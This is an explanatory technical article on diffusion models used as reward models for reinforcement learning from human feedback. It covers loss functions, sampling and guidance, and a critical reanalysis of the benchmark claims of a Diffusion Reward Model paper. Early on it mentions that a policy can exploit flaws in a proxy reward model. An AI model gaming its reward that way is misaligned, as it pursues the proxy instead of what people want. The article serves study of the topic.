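# Diffusion models as reward models for reinforcement learning

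## What a regression reward model predicts, and how a diffusion model can replace it

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer, a generated image or a robot's attempt to stack blocks, so that reinforcement learning can improve it. Most reward models are regressors, which return a single number that is always the same for the same input. Diffusion models, a family of generative models best known for making images, start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a sample, so two runs on the same input can give different results. Researchers have turned them into reward models in several ways. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists reward modelling as one of six roles that diffusion models play in the field, alongside trajectory planning, policy learning, imitation, exploration and simulating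 the environment.

### Reinforcement learning and where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action; the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule that picks the actions is the policy, and the policy is what training changes. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with its states and actions in order. The aim, as Xu and colleagues write it, is a policy π with the highest expected total reward:

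J(π) = E( Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) )

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Language models fit the same scheme if we treat the prompt as the state, the whole answer as a single action, and the model as the policy.

In chess the rules determine the reward, but no rule settles whether an explanation is helpful, so developers collect human judgements and fit a reward model to them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train the policy on example answers. Then they fit a reward model to human preferences. Finally they run reinforcement learning against that reward model, with a penalty that keeps the policy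 close to where it was at the start of this step. Because the reward model is a proxy for what people want, the policy can exploit any flaw in it.

### What a regressor does with a split vote

Suppose raters score an answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Half of them give it 0 and half give it 4. The reward model must return one number, c, and squared-error training picks the c with the smallest average loss:

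½ · (0 − c)² + ½ · (4 − c)²

This comes to 8 at c = 0 or c = 4, and its minimum is 4, at c = 2. The model therefore returns 2, even though nobody gave that score.

For any distribution of ratings, the prediction that minimises expected squared error is the conditional mean, the mean rating given the input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained by regression likewise converges to the average over any "hidden context" that the ratings depend on. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity.

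Statisticians call a distribution with several separate peaks multimodal (here the word doesn't refer to mixing text and images). Split ratings like these are common enough to matter. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 24% of the responses in one dataset of repeated human ratings had received both low and high helpfulness ratings.

Plain reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so the mean is enough. It treats an answer that every rater scores 2 the same as one that splits raters evenly between 0 and 4. But a developer may want to avoid answers that half the users hate, and the mean can't identify them. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a distribution of scores, using a dataset that mixed comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. When they penalised answers with wide distributions, the reward model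 preferred jailbroken responses (harmful answers that a user had tricked out of a chatbot) much less often.

A model can predict a distribution without using diffusion. The simplest version predicts a mean and a standard deviation and treats the scores as Gaussian (a bell curve). For the split vote, it would predict a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation correctly reflects the disagreement, but the curve peaks at 2, where there are no ratings. A model that predicts a probability for each of the five possible ratings can represent the split perfectly. This approach becomes difficult when ratings are continuous or when the reward covers many attributes at once. Ten attributes with five levels each have almost ten million combinations. A more flexible way of representing distributions is most useful in these cases.

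### The Bradley-Terry loss

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead of scores. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the chance that answer A beats answer B:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The Bradley-Terry loss on one comparison is −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The push is strong if the model scored the loser higher, and close to zero if it already scored the winner much higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

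When raters disagree, with a share p of them picking A, the loss is smallest at σ(r_A − r_B) = p, which means a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)) between the two scores. An 80–20 vote gives a gap of 1.39 and an even vote gives 0. Lai and colleagues describe the training as bringing the model's predicted win rates into line with the raters' actual ones. The scores therefore reflect disagreement only through the share of votes each answer gets. A gap of zero can mean that every rater found the two answers equally good or that half the raters strongly prefer each one, and the fitted scores don't show which.

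Pairwise comparisons also omit how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, 80% of whom come from high-income families. The chatbot must learn whether users want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. As an illustration, suppose high-income students value other content at 1 and Pell Grant information at 0, while low-income students value the grant information at 10 and the other content at 0. On average the grant information is worth 2 and the other content 0.8, so regression on these values ranks the grant information first. But the grant information loses a vote 80 to 20, and training with the Bradley-Terry loss gives it a reward 1.39 lower than the other content. The example illustrates a theorem that Bradley-Terry training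 ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to an alternative.

So the two standard losses can produce models that rank the same answers differently. Either kind of model still outputs one fixed number per answer, and "regression reward model" here refers to both.

### Diffusion on a single number

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave diffusion models a training recipe that remains in wide use. Their data were images, but the recipe works just as well on one number, and a single reward makes it easier to follow. Take a clean reward r₀ and mix it with a random draw ε from the standard bell curve:

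rₜ = √ᾱ · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

The number ᾱ sets how much of the original survives. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the step number t rises. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, 1,000 steps that each add a little more noise, ᾱ ends at about 0.00004. The last rₜ contains the original reward multiplied by 0.006, and practically everything else in it is noise. (Letters vary between papers. What Ho and colleagues write as ᾱ is α in some later work, and Lai and colleagues use ᾱ for its square root.)

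Training runs this process many times. Pick a reward from the data, pick a step t at random, draw ε, form rₜ, and have a neural network predict ε from rₜ and t. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

( ε − ε̂(rₜ, t) )²

In a reward model, the network also receives the prompt and the answer, so it learns the distribution of rewards for that answer. In flow matching, a close variant of diffusion, the network predicts the direction from noise to data.

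This is squared-error regression again, and it has the same consequence. The best possible network returns the average of all the noises that could have produced rₜ. A rearrangement of the mixing formula turns its output into an estimate of the clean reward,

r̂₀ = (rₜ − √(1 − ᾱ) · ε̂) / √ᾱ

and that estimate is a mean too: the average clean reward given the noisy one. In images, as Lai and colleagues note, such averages look blurry. A diffusion model gets away from the mean only because sampling does not stop at the first estimate.

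To draw a sample, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the sampler removes a small part of it, then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Ho and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times per image. The steps have to be small because each one draws from a single bell curve, an approximation that is accurate only for small changes.

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a quicker route, which goes by the initials DDIM. They noticed that the training loss depends only on how noisy each rₜ is, and that the path by which the noise accumulated makes no difference to it. The same trained network therefore supports other ways of travelling back, including one that adds no fresh noise and skips most of the steps. Writing ᾱ′ for the signal level at the next stop, the update is

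r′ = √ᾱ′ · r̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ′) · ε̂

Each DDIM step takes the current estimate of the clean value and adds back the estimated noise at the lower level. Song and colleagues produced good images 10 to 50 times faster this way. The procedure is deterministic once it has its starting noise, but that noise is random, so a reward model that samples with DDIM can return a different score on every run unless someone fixes the seed.

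### Why sampling ends at a peak

The split vote becomes easier to handle after a change of scale. Let −1 stand for a rating of 0 and +1 for a rating of 4, each with a chance of one half. The mean is now 0. For this distribution the best denoiser has an exact formula:

r̂₀ = tanh( √ᾱ · rₜ / (1 − ᾱ) )

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1 and passes through 0. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Given rₜ, the odds that the clean value was +1 rather than −1 are exp(2√ᾱ · rₜ / (1 − ᾱ)), and the average of +1 and −1 weighted by those odds is the tanh in the formula.

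When ᾱ = 0.5 and rₜ = 0.5, the formula gives tanh(0.707), or about 0.61, because the clean value has an 80% chance of being +1 and a 20% chance of being −1. On the raters' scale, 0.61 is a rating of 3.2, which nobody gave either. DDIM then continues from this point in three steps.

| Signal level ᾱ | Current value | Denoiser's estimate of the clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
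| 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | finished |

As ᾱ rises, the divisor 1 − ᾱ shrinks and the S-curve steepens, so even a value slightly above zero produces an estimate close to +1. The estimate pulls the sample upwards, and the higher sample moves the next estimate even closer to +1. In this example, every positive start ends at +1 and every negative start at −1. Half the starts are positive, so half the samples land on each peak, just as half the raters gave each score. The original sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so its samples can still change sign on the way. Starting from 0.5 in the first row, it would end at +1 about 80% of the time.

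*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) analyses the same two-point dataset. Early in sampling there is one stable point, midway between the two data points. Once the noise falls below a critical level, it splits into two branches that lead to the two data points, and each sample becomes "trapped" on one of them. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the two-point analysis to data with many dimensions, where the midpoint also becomes unstable as the noise falls.

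If the raters split 80 to 20 instead, the formula gains a constant inside the tanh, equal to ½ · ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 0.69. The first estimate from pure noise is then 0.6, which is again the mean. With a perfect denoiser and small steps, 80% of the samples end at +1.

The example also shows two ways a diffusion model can lose the peaks. First, a sampler that went from pure noise to a final output in a single step would return the first estimate, which is almost exactly the mean, so it would do no better than a regressor. Second, the training data may not contain the peaks. If a dataset stores only the average of its raters' scores, the split answer appears in it as a 2, and a diffusion model that fits the data well will generate 2.

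### Classifier-free guidance

Samplers often add one more device, which matters a good deal when the sample is a reward. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wanted images that matched their labels more closely. During training they sometimes replaced the label with a blank, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without the condition. During sampling they combined the two predictions and exaggerated the difference between them. With c for the condition and ω for the guidance scale:

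ε̂(guided) = ε̂(rₜ) + ω · ( ε̂(rₜ, c) − ε̂(rₜ) )

At ω = 0 the model ignores the condition. At ω = 1 it samples the conditional distribution it has learned, and above 1 it overshoots in the direction of the condition. (The original paper's w equals ω − 1.)

Stronger guidance makes the samples less diverse. On a toy problem with three bell-curve classes, Ho and Salimans show that each class moves away from the others and shrinks into a smaller region as guidance grows. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) reports a similar result on a two-dimensional grid of points, where guidance removed the outliers but bunched the samples in the centre of the data.

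Losing diversity can be a good trade for images, but a reward model needs that diversity to show how ratings vary. Suppose that ratings over all answers split evenly between −1 and +1, and that one answer gets −1 from 20% of raters and +1 from 80%. At ω = 1, about one sample in five lands on −1. Guidance roughly targets a distribution in which the odds between the peaks are raised to the power ω, so at ω = 3 the chance of −1 falls to one in 65. Lai and colleagues show that guided sampling does not in general follow this target distribution exactly, so this figure is only a rough estimate. Guidance does shift samples towards +1 in this example, because the extra term pushes that way at every noise level. A reward model that samples with a guidance scale well above 1 may still rank answers well, but the spread of its samples no longer measures how many raters disagreed.

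### Denoising error as a score

A trained denoiser can also score an item without generating anything. We add a known amount of noise to the item, have the network predict the noise, and measure the squared error of the prediction, called the denoising error. This error tends to be lower for items that resemble the training data.

The link to probability is more than an intuition. A diffusion model generates data through a long chain of small steps, each a draw from a bell curve, and Ho and colleagues bound the negative log-likelihood of an item x₀ by comparing each of these steps with the ideal reverse step. Comparing two bell curves of equal width comes down to the squared distance between their centres, and that distance is proportional to the error in the predicted noise. The result has the form

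−log p(x₀) ≤ C + Σₜ wₜ · E( ε − ε̂(xₜ, t) )²

where the wₜ are known weights and C covers the two ends of the chain. If an item's weighted denoising error, summed over all noise levels, is low, its log-likelihood cannot be very low. That makes the negative of the error usable as a score.

The sum over noise levels is essential, as the two-peak example shows. At ᾱ = 0.5, the value +1, which makes up half the data, has an expected squared error of about 0.45, while the value 0, which never occurs in the data, has a slightly lower error of 0.39. A score from this noise level alone would therefore rank 0 above +1. This happens because heavy noise blurs the two peaks together, so the denoiser's estimates often lie near the middle. At ᾱ = 0.95, where there is less noise, the error is practically zero for +1 and about 16 for 0.

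The standard training loss drops the weights wₜ, so the plain average of the errors is a reweighted version of the bound. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights on purpose. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, training on the true bound gave a slightly better likelihood than training without the weights (3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75, where lower is better) but much worse images. FID, a measure of distance from real images, was 13.51 with the true bound and 3.17 without the weights. They also found that most of the information their models needed to encode an image exactly described details too fine to see. A better likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee better images, and when denoising error is used as a reward, the differences it measures may not be the ones that matter for the task.

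### Four ways to make a reward model

These parts combine into four kinds of reward model, which differ in what the diffusion model works on and in what comes out.

The most direct way to replace a regression reward model is to have a diffusion model generate the reward. The model is conditioned on the behaviour and denoises a number or a short list of numbers, so each run produces one possible score. Wang and colleagues' Diffusion Reward Model scores language-model answers this way. The scores from many runs form a histogram, which can have two peaks where the raters were split between two opinions. A single run gives the policy a noisy training signal. Averaging many runs reduces the noise, but it also moves the reward back towards the mean that a regressor would have returned.

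Scoring by denoising error adds noise to the behaviour itself. A developer trains the diffusion model on examples of good behaviour, such as recordings of a task done well, and rewards the policy when its behaviour has a low denoising error. This method needs no ratings, but it measures resemblance to the examples, so a good solution that looks unlike any of them will score badly.

Comparing two models removes part of that problem. If one model has learned good behaviour and another has learned behaviour in general, features common to both largely cancel when one denoising error is subtracted from the other. Preference learning theory also supports this comparison. Lai and colleagues explain that, under a penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point, the log-likelihood ratio between the tuned policy and the original acts as an implicit reward. With diffusion models this ratio is an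 approximation, and it is less reliable than either model's likelihood estimate because subtracting one bound from another does not bound the true difference. Ho and Salimans raise a related doubt about the ratio between a conditional and an unconditional model, which in theory gives a classifier but is not guaranteed to give a good one if the models do not match the data.

The last option uses the diffusion model as a source of features. A denoiser that has learned to clean up images must represent their content internally, and a small head can map that internal representation to a score. The head is trained like any other regression reward model, typically with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the points above about split votes also apply to it.

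Of the four methods, only generating the reward yields a distribution of rewards. The other three also use a diffusion model, but they return one number per evaluation. That number may vary between runs because measuring a denoising error requires drawing fresh noise, but this variation comes from sampling and would occur even if every rater agreed.

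## A diffusion head that generates rewards for language-model answers

The Diffusion Reward Model (DRM) of Wang and colleagues scores a chatbot's answers by generating rewards for them. A frozen language model with 7.5 billion parameters summarises the prompt and the answer as a long list of numbers. A diffusion model with 12 million parameters then generates a reward from that summary. One version, DRM-Multi, generates ratings for 19 attributes at once, such as helpfulness, coherence and safety. The other, DRM-Pref, generates a single number.

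### From an answer to a score

The frozen language model, or encoder, is FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 (FsfairX). It is itself a regression reward model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Its final small layer, the value head, turns the network's internal state after the last word into one score. Wang and colleagues removed that layer and kept the internal state, h. The diffusion model therefore starts from features that already help separate preferred answers from rejected ones, but it can't recover anything the encoder leaves out of h. Since the encoder's weights never change, Wang and colleagues computed h once per example and stored it.

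The diffusion head is a transformer with only three blocks. At each denoising step it takes in the noisy reward vector, a mask that marks which attributes have labels, the step number t, and h. One layer combines the rewards and the mask into a single vector. Two small networks turn t and h into another vector, which rescales and shifts the values inside every block. The last layer outputs the estimated noise in each attribute. The whole reward vector forms one token, so there are no other tokens for attention to relate it to, and the attributes influence each other only because the layers mix them.

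To score an answer, DRM starts from 32 random draws and denoises each one in 10 DDIM steps, with a guidance scale of 7. DRM-Multi averages the resulting vectors over the samples and then over the attributes with equal weight, so verbosity counts as much as truthfulness. Averaging over samples moves the score towards the mean that a regressor would predict, so any gain in accuracy has to come from something else, such as a larger head, better training or the guidance.

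### Training on attribute ratings

DRM-Multi was trained on 569,000 rated answers, a corpus taken from ArmoRM, an earlier regression reward model with the same 19 attributes. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) lists what each of the corpus's eight source datasets covers. HelpSteer rates helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. BeaverTails only marks whether an answer is safe, and CodeUltraFeedback rates five qualities of code. Each example therefore has labels for only some of the attributes.

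The mask m deals with the gaps. It has a 1 for each attribute with a label and a 0 for the rest, and the loss counts only the labelled attributes:

L_denoise = (1 / |m|) · Σₖ mₖ · ( ε̂ₖ − εₖ )²

Here k runs over the attributes and |m| is the number of labels. A BeaverTails answer is labeled only for safety, so the other 18 attributes hold a placeholder value of zero and only the error on safety affects training. This lets one network learn from all eight datasets. But attributes from different datasets almost never appear together, so the data contain very little information about how safety and coherence vary jointly.

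When DRM-Multi scores an answer, it sets the whole mask to 1 and generates all 19 attributes together, although no training example had a full set of labels. Wang and colleagues also tried generating the attributes in groups, using the masks from training. On RewardBench v2, where a reward model mostly has to pick the best of four answers, generating all the attributes together scored 65.6% and generating them in groups scored 65.1%. They suggest that joint generation makes better use of structure across attributes. But DRM-Multi's score on this benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across random seeds, so the difference could easily be chance.

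Breadth of data seems to matter more. A five-attribute version trained on 240,000 UltraFeedback examples scored 54.6% on RewardBench v2, while a 19-attribute version trained on 284,000 examples scored 63.9%. The broader dataset also included new kinds of prompts, such as code and safety questions, so this experiment can't separate the effect of more attributes from that of more varied text.

### Training on pairs without ratings

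DRM-Pref learned from 273,000 pairs in the Tulu 3 preference mixture. Each pair has a preferred answer and a rejected one, with no ratings. Denoising needs a clean value to add noise to, so Wang and colleagues invented one: the winner's target is +0.5 and the loser's is −0.5, a fixed margin of 1. They then added a Bradley-Terry term:

L_pair = L_denoise + 0.5 · L_BT

L_BT = −log σ( r̂₀(winner) − r̂₀(loser) )

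Here r̂₀ is the network's one-step estimate of the clean reward.

The invented targets limit what the learned distribution can mean. If answers with a given h win 60% of their comparisons, then 60% of their targets are +0.5 and 40% are −0.5. A perfect model trained on the denoising loss alone would learn exactly these two peaks. The distribution's mean is the win rate minus one half, which makes it a Borda count against whichever opponents the dataset contains.

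Two peaks can therefore appear even when the raters agree. If every rater places a mediocre answer below the good answers and above the bad ones, and it is compared with good and bad answers equally often, half of its targets are +0.5 and half are −0.5. An answer that half the raters love and half hate could get the same targets. The peaks also stay at +0.5 and −0.5 however strongly the raters feel.

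The Bradley-Terry term keeps the samples from following the win rate exactly. If both estimates reach their targets of ±0.5, the gap between them is 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a win probability of σ(1), or 73%. The Bradley-Terry term still pushes for a wider gap, while the denoising loss pulls the estimates back toward their targets, so training settles on a compromise.

Guidance distorts the proportions further. Because winners and losers are equally common overall, the approximation from the previous section applies, and a guidance scale of 7 raises the odds between the peaks to the seventh power. A win rate of 60% would put about 94% of the samples on the upper peak. DRM-Pref can still rank answers, since a higher win rate gives a higher average, but the proportions in its histogram don't match the win rate.

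### What the pairwise loss bounds

A reward model that outputs distributions has a natural definition of the chance that one answer beats another. Draw a reward for each answer, apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference, and average over many draws. Writing u for the difference between the winner's reward and the loser's, the corresponding loss is

L_dist = −log E[ σ(u) ]

Wang and colleagues train with the logarithm inside the average, E[ −log σ(u) ]. They justify this with Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Since −log is convex,

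−log E[ σ(u) ] ≤ E[ −log σ(u) ]

Lowering the right-hand side therefore lowers an upper bound on the left-hand side, though the two can still be far apart. If u is always 0, both equal 0.69. If u is +2 half the time and −2 the other half, the average win probability is still one half, so the left-hand side stays at 0.69, but the right-hand side rises to 1.13. Because −log σ(u) is convex in u, for a given average u the right-hand side is smallest when u does not vary. The Bradley-Terry term thus favours narrow distributions, which is awkward for a model meant to preserve disagreement.

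The inequality also assumes that the rewards are samples from the model's distribution, but training uses the one-step estimates r̂₀, which are closer to averages than to samples, especially when the noise is heavy. Wang and colleagues therefore call their loss an "upper-bound-style surrogate" and say it is not exactly equivalent to the distribution-level loss.

### Gaussian, categorical and quantile heads

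Several earlier reward models also predict distributions, usually in a single pass through the network. A Gaussian head can't represent a multimodal distribution, but a categorical or quantile head can, so Wang and colleagues are only partly right when they argue that each of these models assumes a form that rules out multiple peaks.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, use a Gaussian head. Their model, URM, predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each attribute and treats the attributes as independent. They tried two ways to train it. Maximum likelihood fits the bell curve to the ratings in the usual way. The alternative draws a random score from the curve and penalises its squared distance from the rating R. Averaged over the draws, that penalty is

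(μ − R)² + s²

The second term is smallest when s is zero, whatever the ratings are, so training on this loss keeps shrinking the spread the model is supposed to learn.

Lou and colleagues tested both losses on top of FsfairX, along with a deterministic control. FsfairX alone scored 84.4 on the first version of RewardBench. After training on HelpSteer2, a dataset of attribute ratings, the control scored 88.3, maximum likelihood 87.6, and the sampled penalty, which favours zero spread, 89.9. The control thus achieved most of the gain without predicting a distribution.

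DPRM, a 2024 model by Li and colleagues, has a categorical head that predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of reward levels. Its training loss comes from optimal transport, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Predicting a 3 when the correct reward is 4 therefore gives a smaller loss than predicting a 0.

Dorka's Quantile Reward Model (QRM) has a quantile head. The 25% quantile, for example, is the value that a quarter of the ratings fall below. To learn the quantile τ, the head pays τ per point when its prediction is too low and 1 − τ per point when it is too high. Take the answer that half the raters score 0 and half score 4. For τ = 0.25, a prediction c between the two has an expected cost of

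½ · 0.25 · (4 − c) + ½ · 0.75 · c = 0.5 + 0.25c

which is smallest at c = 0. For τ = 0.75 the best prediction is 4. QRM predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, so a perfect head would put nine of them at 0 and nine at 4, which describes the split well. Dorka in fact presents QRM as a way to capture multimodal preferences.

Quantile heads have other weaknesses. Because QRM fits each quantile separately, its 60% quantile can be lower than its 55% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. QRM also combines attributes by averaging their quantiles, as if all attributes rose and fell together. Suppose an answer is either helpful and unsafe (1 and 0) or unhelpful and safe (0 and 1), with equal probability. The average of the two attributes is always 0.5, but QRM's combined distribution would have half its mass at 0 and half at 1. DRM-Multi can generate each pair of scores as a whole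 vector, so the average is 0.5 each time, if its training data contain answers labeled for both attributes.

### Benchmark scores

Wang and colleagues tested DRM on five benchmarks. Besides RewardBench v2, they used PPE, which has one part based on human votes and another based on answers that a program can check; RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness; RM-Bench, which contains subtle errors and misleading differences in style; and JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. These are the accuracies they report, in per cent:

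| Reward model | Average | RMB | RewardBench v2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | PPE votes | PPE checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRM-Multi | 66.2 | 78.0 | 65.6 | 58.6 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| DRM-Pref | 65.8 | 78.2 | 65.7 | 57.1 | 68.1 | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| ArmoRM | 62.3 | 64.6 | 66.5 | 53.2 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 61.4 |
| FsfairX | 64.3 | 70.2 | 62.9 | 56.6 | 71.7 | 63.1 | 61.1 |
| URM | 66.1 | 65.7 | 73.9 | 64.1 | 72.0 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
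| QRM (8B) | 64.1 | 61.1 | 70.7 | 62.6 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 76.9 | 81.2 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 70.6 | 75.1 |

Over ten random seeds, DRM-Multi's average was 65.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so luck in sampling doesn't explain its lead over ArmoRM.

DRM-Multi's score on RewardBench v2 depends heavily on the sampler's settings. The score falls from 65.6 to 57.6 at a guidance scale of 1, where the model samples the distribution it has learned, and to the same level at a scale of 14. With 50 denoising steps instead of 10, it drops to 51.3. More, smaller steps normally follow a diffusion model's path more accurately, so DRM-Multi's best scores come from a rough approximation to a strongly guided distribution. Wang and colleagues conclude that a reward needs fewer steps than an image does, which would explain why 10 steps are enough but not why the score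 is 14 points lower with 50.

### How well matched the comparison is

The paper's main claim is that DRM-Multi beats ArmoRM and QRM with the same data and encoder, which "isolates the reward head as the source of the improvement". The data and encoder are roughly the same for ArmoRM. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) confirms that ArmoRM extends FsfairX, and the attribute ratings are the same. But ArmoRM also has a gating network that weights the attributes differently for each prompt, while DRM-Multi uses a plain average. According to Dorka's list, the gating network was trained on about a million preference pairs, which DRM-Multi did not use. A cleaner test, which Wang and colleagues don't report, would give a regression head with 12 million parameters the same features and ratings and average its outputs in the same way.

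More than half of DRM-Multi's gain over ArmoRM comes from RMB, but the two RMB scores in the table cover different sets of tests. For both helpfulness and harmlessness, RMB has a test on pairs and a harder Best-of-N test, in which the reward model must rank the best answer above every other answer in a list. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives ArmoRM's 64.6 as its average over all four tests, and reports 78.7 for helpfulness and 66.3 for harmlessness on pairs alone. DRM-Multi's 78.0 covers only pairs. Wang and colleagues report its results on all four tests elsewhere in their paper, and the average is 70.4. When all four tests are counted for both models, DRM-Multi's lead over ArmoRM on RMB shrinks from 13.4 points to 5.8, and DRM-Multi's overall average falls from 66.2 to 65.0.

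The correction matters even more for the comparison with FsfairX. Wang and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from Liu and colleagues, whose RMB scores for several models match Zhou and colleagues' four-test averages. FsfairX's 70.2 is therefore almost certainly a four-test average too, and DRM-Multi's lead on RMB shrinks to 0.2 points. Overall, DRM-Multi scores 65.0 and FsfairX 64.3. FsfairX, the scalar model that supplies DRM's encoder, is thus a stronger baseline than ArmoRM, and a diffusion head with 569,000 extra ratings improves on it by only 0.7 points.

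Part of that improvement comes from RewardBench v2, which Wang and colleagues also used to choose DRM's settings. They searched over head size, learning rate, noise schedule and other options, and kept the best combination. The guidance scale and number of steps they chose also scored best in their tests on this benchmark. Changing the architecture alone moved the score between 54.8 and 62.9, so tuning could have had a large effect. Without RewardBench v2, and with the corrected RMB score, DRM-Multi averages 64.8 and FsfairX 64.5. Even after tuning, DRM still scores below ArmoRM on RewardBench v2.

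Another problem is that two JudgeBench scores differ between papers. Wang and colleagues list ArmoRM at 53.2 and FsfairX at 56.6, while Liu and colleagues report 59.7 and 59.9. If Wang and colleagues ran both models on the same questions as DRM, their scores are the right ones for comparing these three models. But the scores they list for URM and QRM match those of Liu and colleagues, so those two may come from a different version of the test.

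The gap between 66.2 and 64.1 can't show that a diffusion head is better than a quantile head, because DRM and the QRM version that Wang and colleagues tested differ in both encoder and data. That version, QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, is built on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and uses only the five HelpSteer attributes. Dorka's original QRM used the same encoder as DRM, a frozen FsfairX, and the same 19 attributes. It scored 91.2 on the first RewardBench, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, so the quantile head gained 0.4 points in that closely matched comparison.

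Each distributional model started from a scalar one, so comparing it with that scalar model is more informative. The averages below cover the same six columns, with DRM-Multi's RMB score corrected. FsfairX's scores come from Wang and colleagues, and the other baselines' scores come from Liu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' comparison also includes the larger QRM, which Dorka built on a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model.

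| Distributional model | Average | Scalar model it started from | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRM-Multi | 65.0 | FsfairX | 64.3 |
| URM | 66.1 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.4 |
| QRM (8B) | 64.1 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 65.1 |
| QRM (27B) | 60.1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.4 |

Of the four, only DRM-Multi beats its starting point, and the margin is small. The rows use different training data, so the table can't be used to rank the heads. It does suggest that replacing a scalar head with a distributional one has done little to improve benchmark accuracy.

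Better training data has had a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues trained Skywork-Reward-V2 with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million curated pairs. The version in Wang and colleagues' table averages 76.9, and another 8-billion-parameter version, based on Llama 3.1, averages 84.0. Quantity alone doesn't explain these scores, because in an earlier run about 290,000 of the curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. DRM-Pref used almost as many pairs but kept its encoder frozen, while Liu and colleagues trained the whole network, so data quality isn't the only difference between the two results.

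### Accuracy beyond the mean

Benchmarks that compare average scores make little use of a reward distribution, so Wang and colleagues also tried using its spread. For a pair of answers, they estimated the probability p that one answer's sampled reward exceeds the other's, and defined the uncertainty as 1 − |2p − 1|. This is 1 when the samples favour each answer equally often and 0 when they all favour the same answer. When DRM-Multi abstained on the 30% of RMB's helpfulness pairs where it was least certain, its accuracy was 88.1% on the remaining pairs, up from 80.8% on all pairs. Across PPE's checkable tasks, where the reward model picks from many answers, a similar rule raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average.

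A scalar reward model can also abstain by skipping the pairs with the smallest difference in score. Wang and colleagues don't compare DRM with this rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on having a distribution.

They also tested a rule that never abstains. It subtracts 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean reward before ranking, which penalizes answers more when their sampled rewards vary more. The rule helped in all nine settings, but by at most 0.4 points. With 32 candidate answers per prompt on PPE, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 57.8%.

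## Whether the generated rewards match real disagreement between raters

Wang and colleagues compared DRM's samples with the ratings that several people gave to the same answers. Histograms of the samples have several peaks more often when raters are divided, but more than a third also have several peaks when raters nearly agree. The samples therefore only weakly indicate how people disagree about a particular answer.

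### How often raters split

The human ratings come from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Their makers had released only aggregated ratings until Zhang, Wang and colleagues published the individual ones in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer on a five-point scale. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers and marked their preference as slight or significant.

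The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the sharpest disagreements. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a final filter that kept only answers whose helpfulness ratings were within 2 points of each other, so no answer with both a 0 and a 4 survived. The filter removed about 10% of the samples. The individual ratings include them again, and Wang and colleagues counted the splits:

| Dataset and attribute | Wide disagreement | Separate clusters | Polarised |
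|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 43.49% | 28.20% | 24.34% |
| HelpSteer2, correctness | 41.99% | 27.79% | 24.24% |
| MultiPref, overall preference | 45.64% | 37.23% | 11.40% |
| MultiPref, helpfulness | 42.77% | 34.37% | 9.94% |

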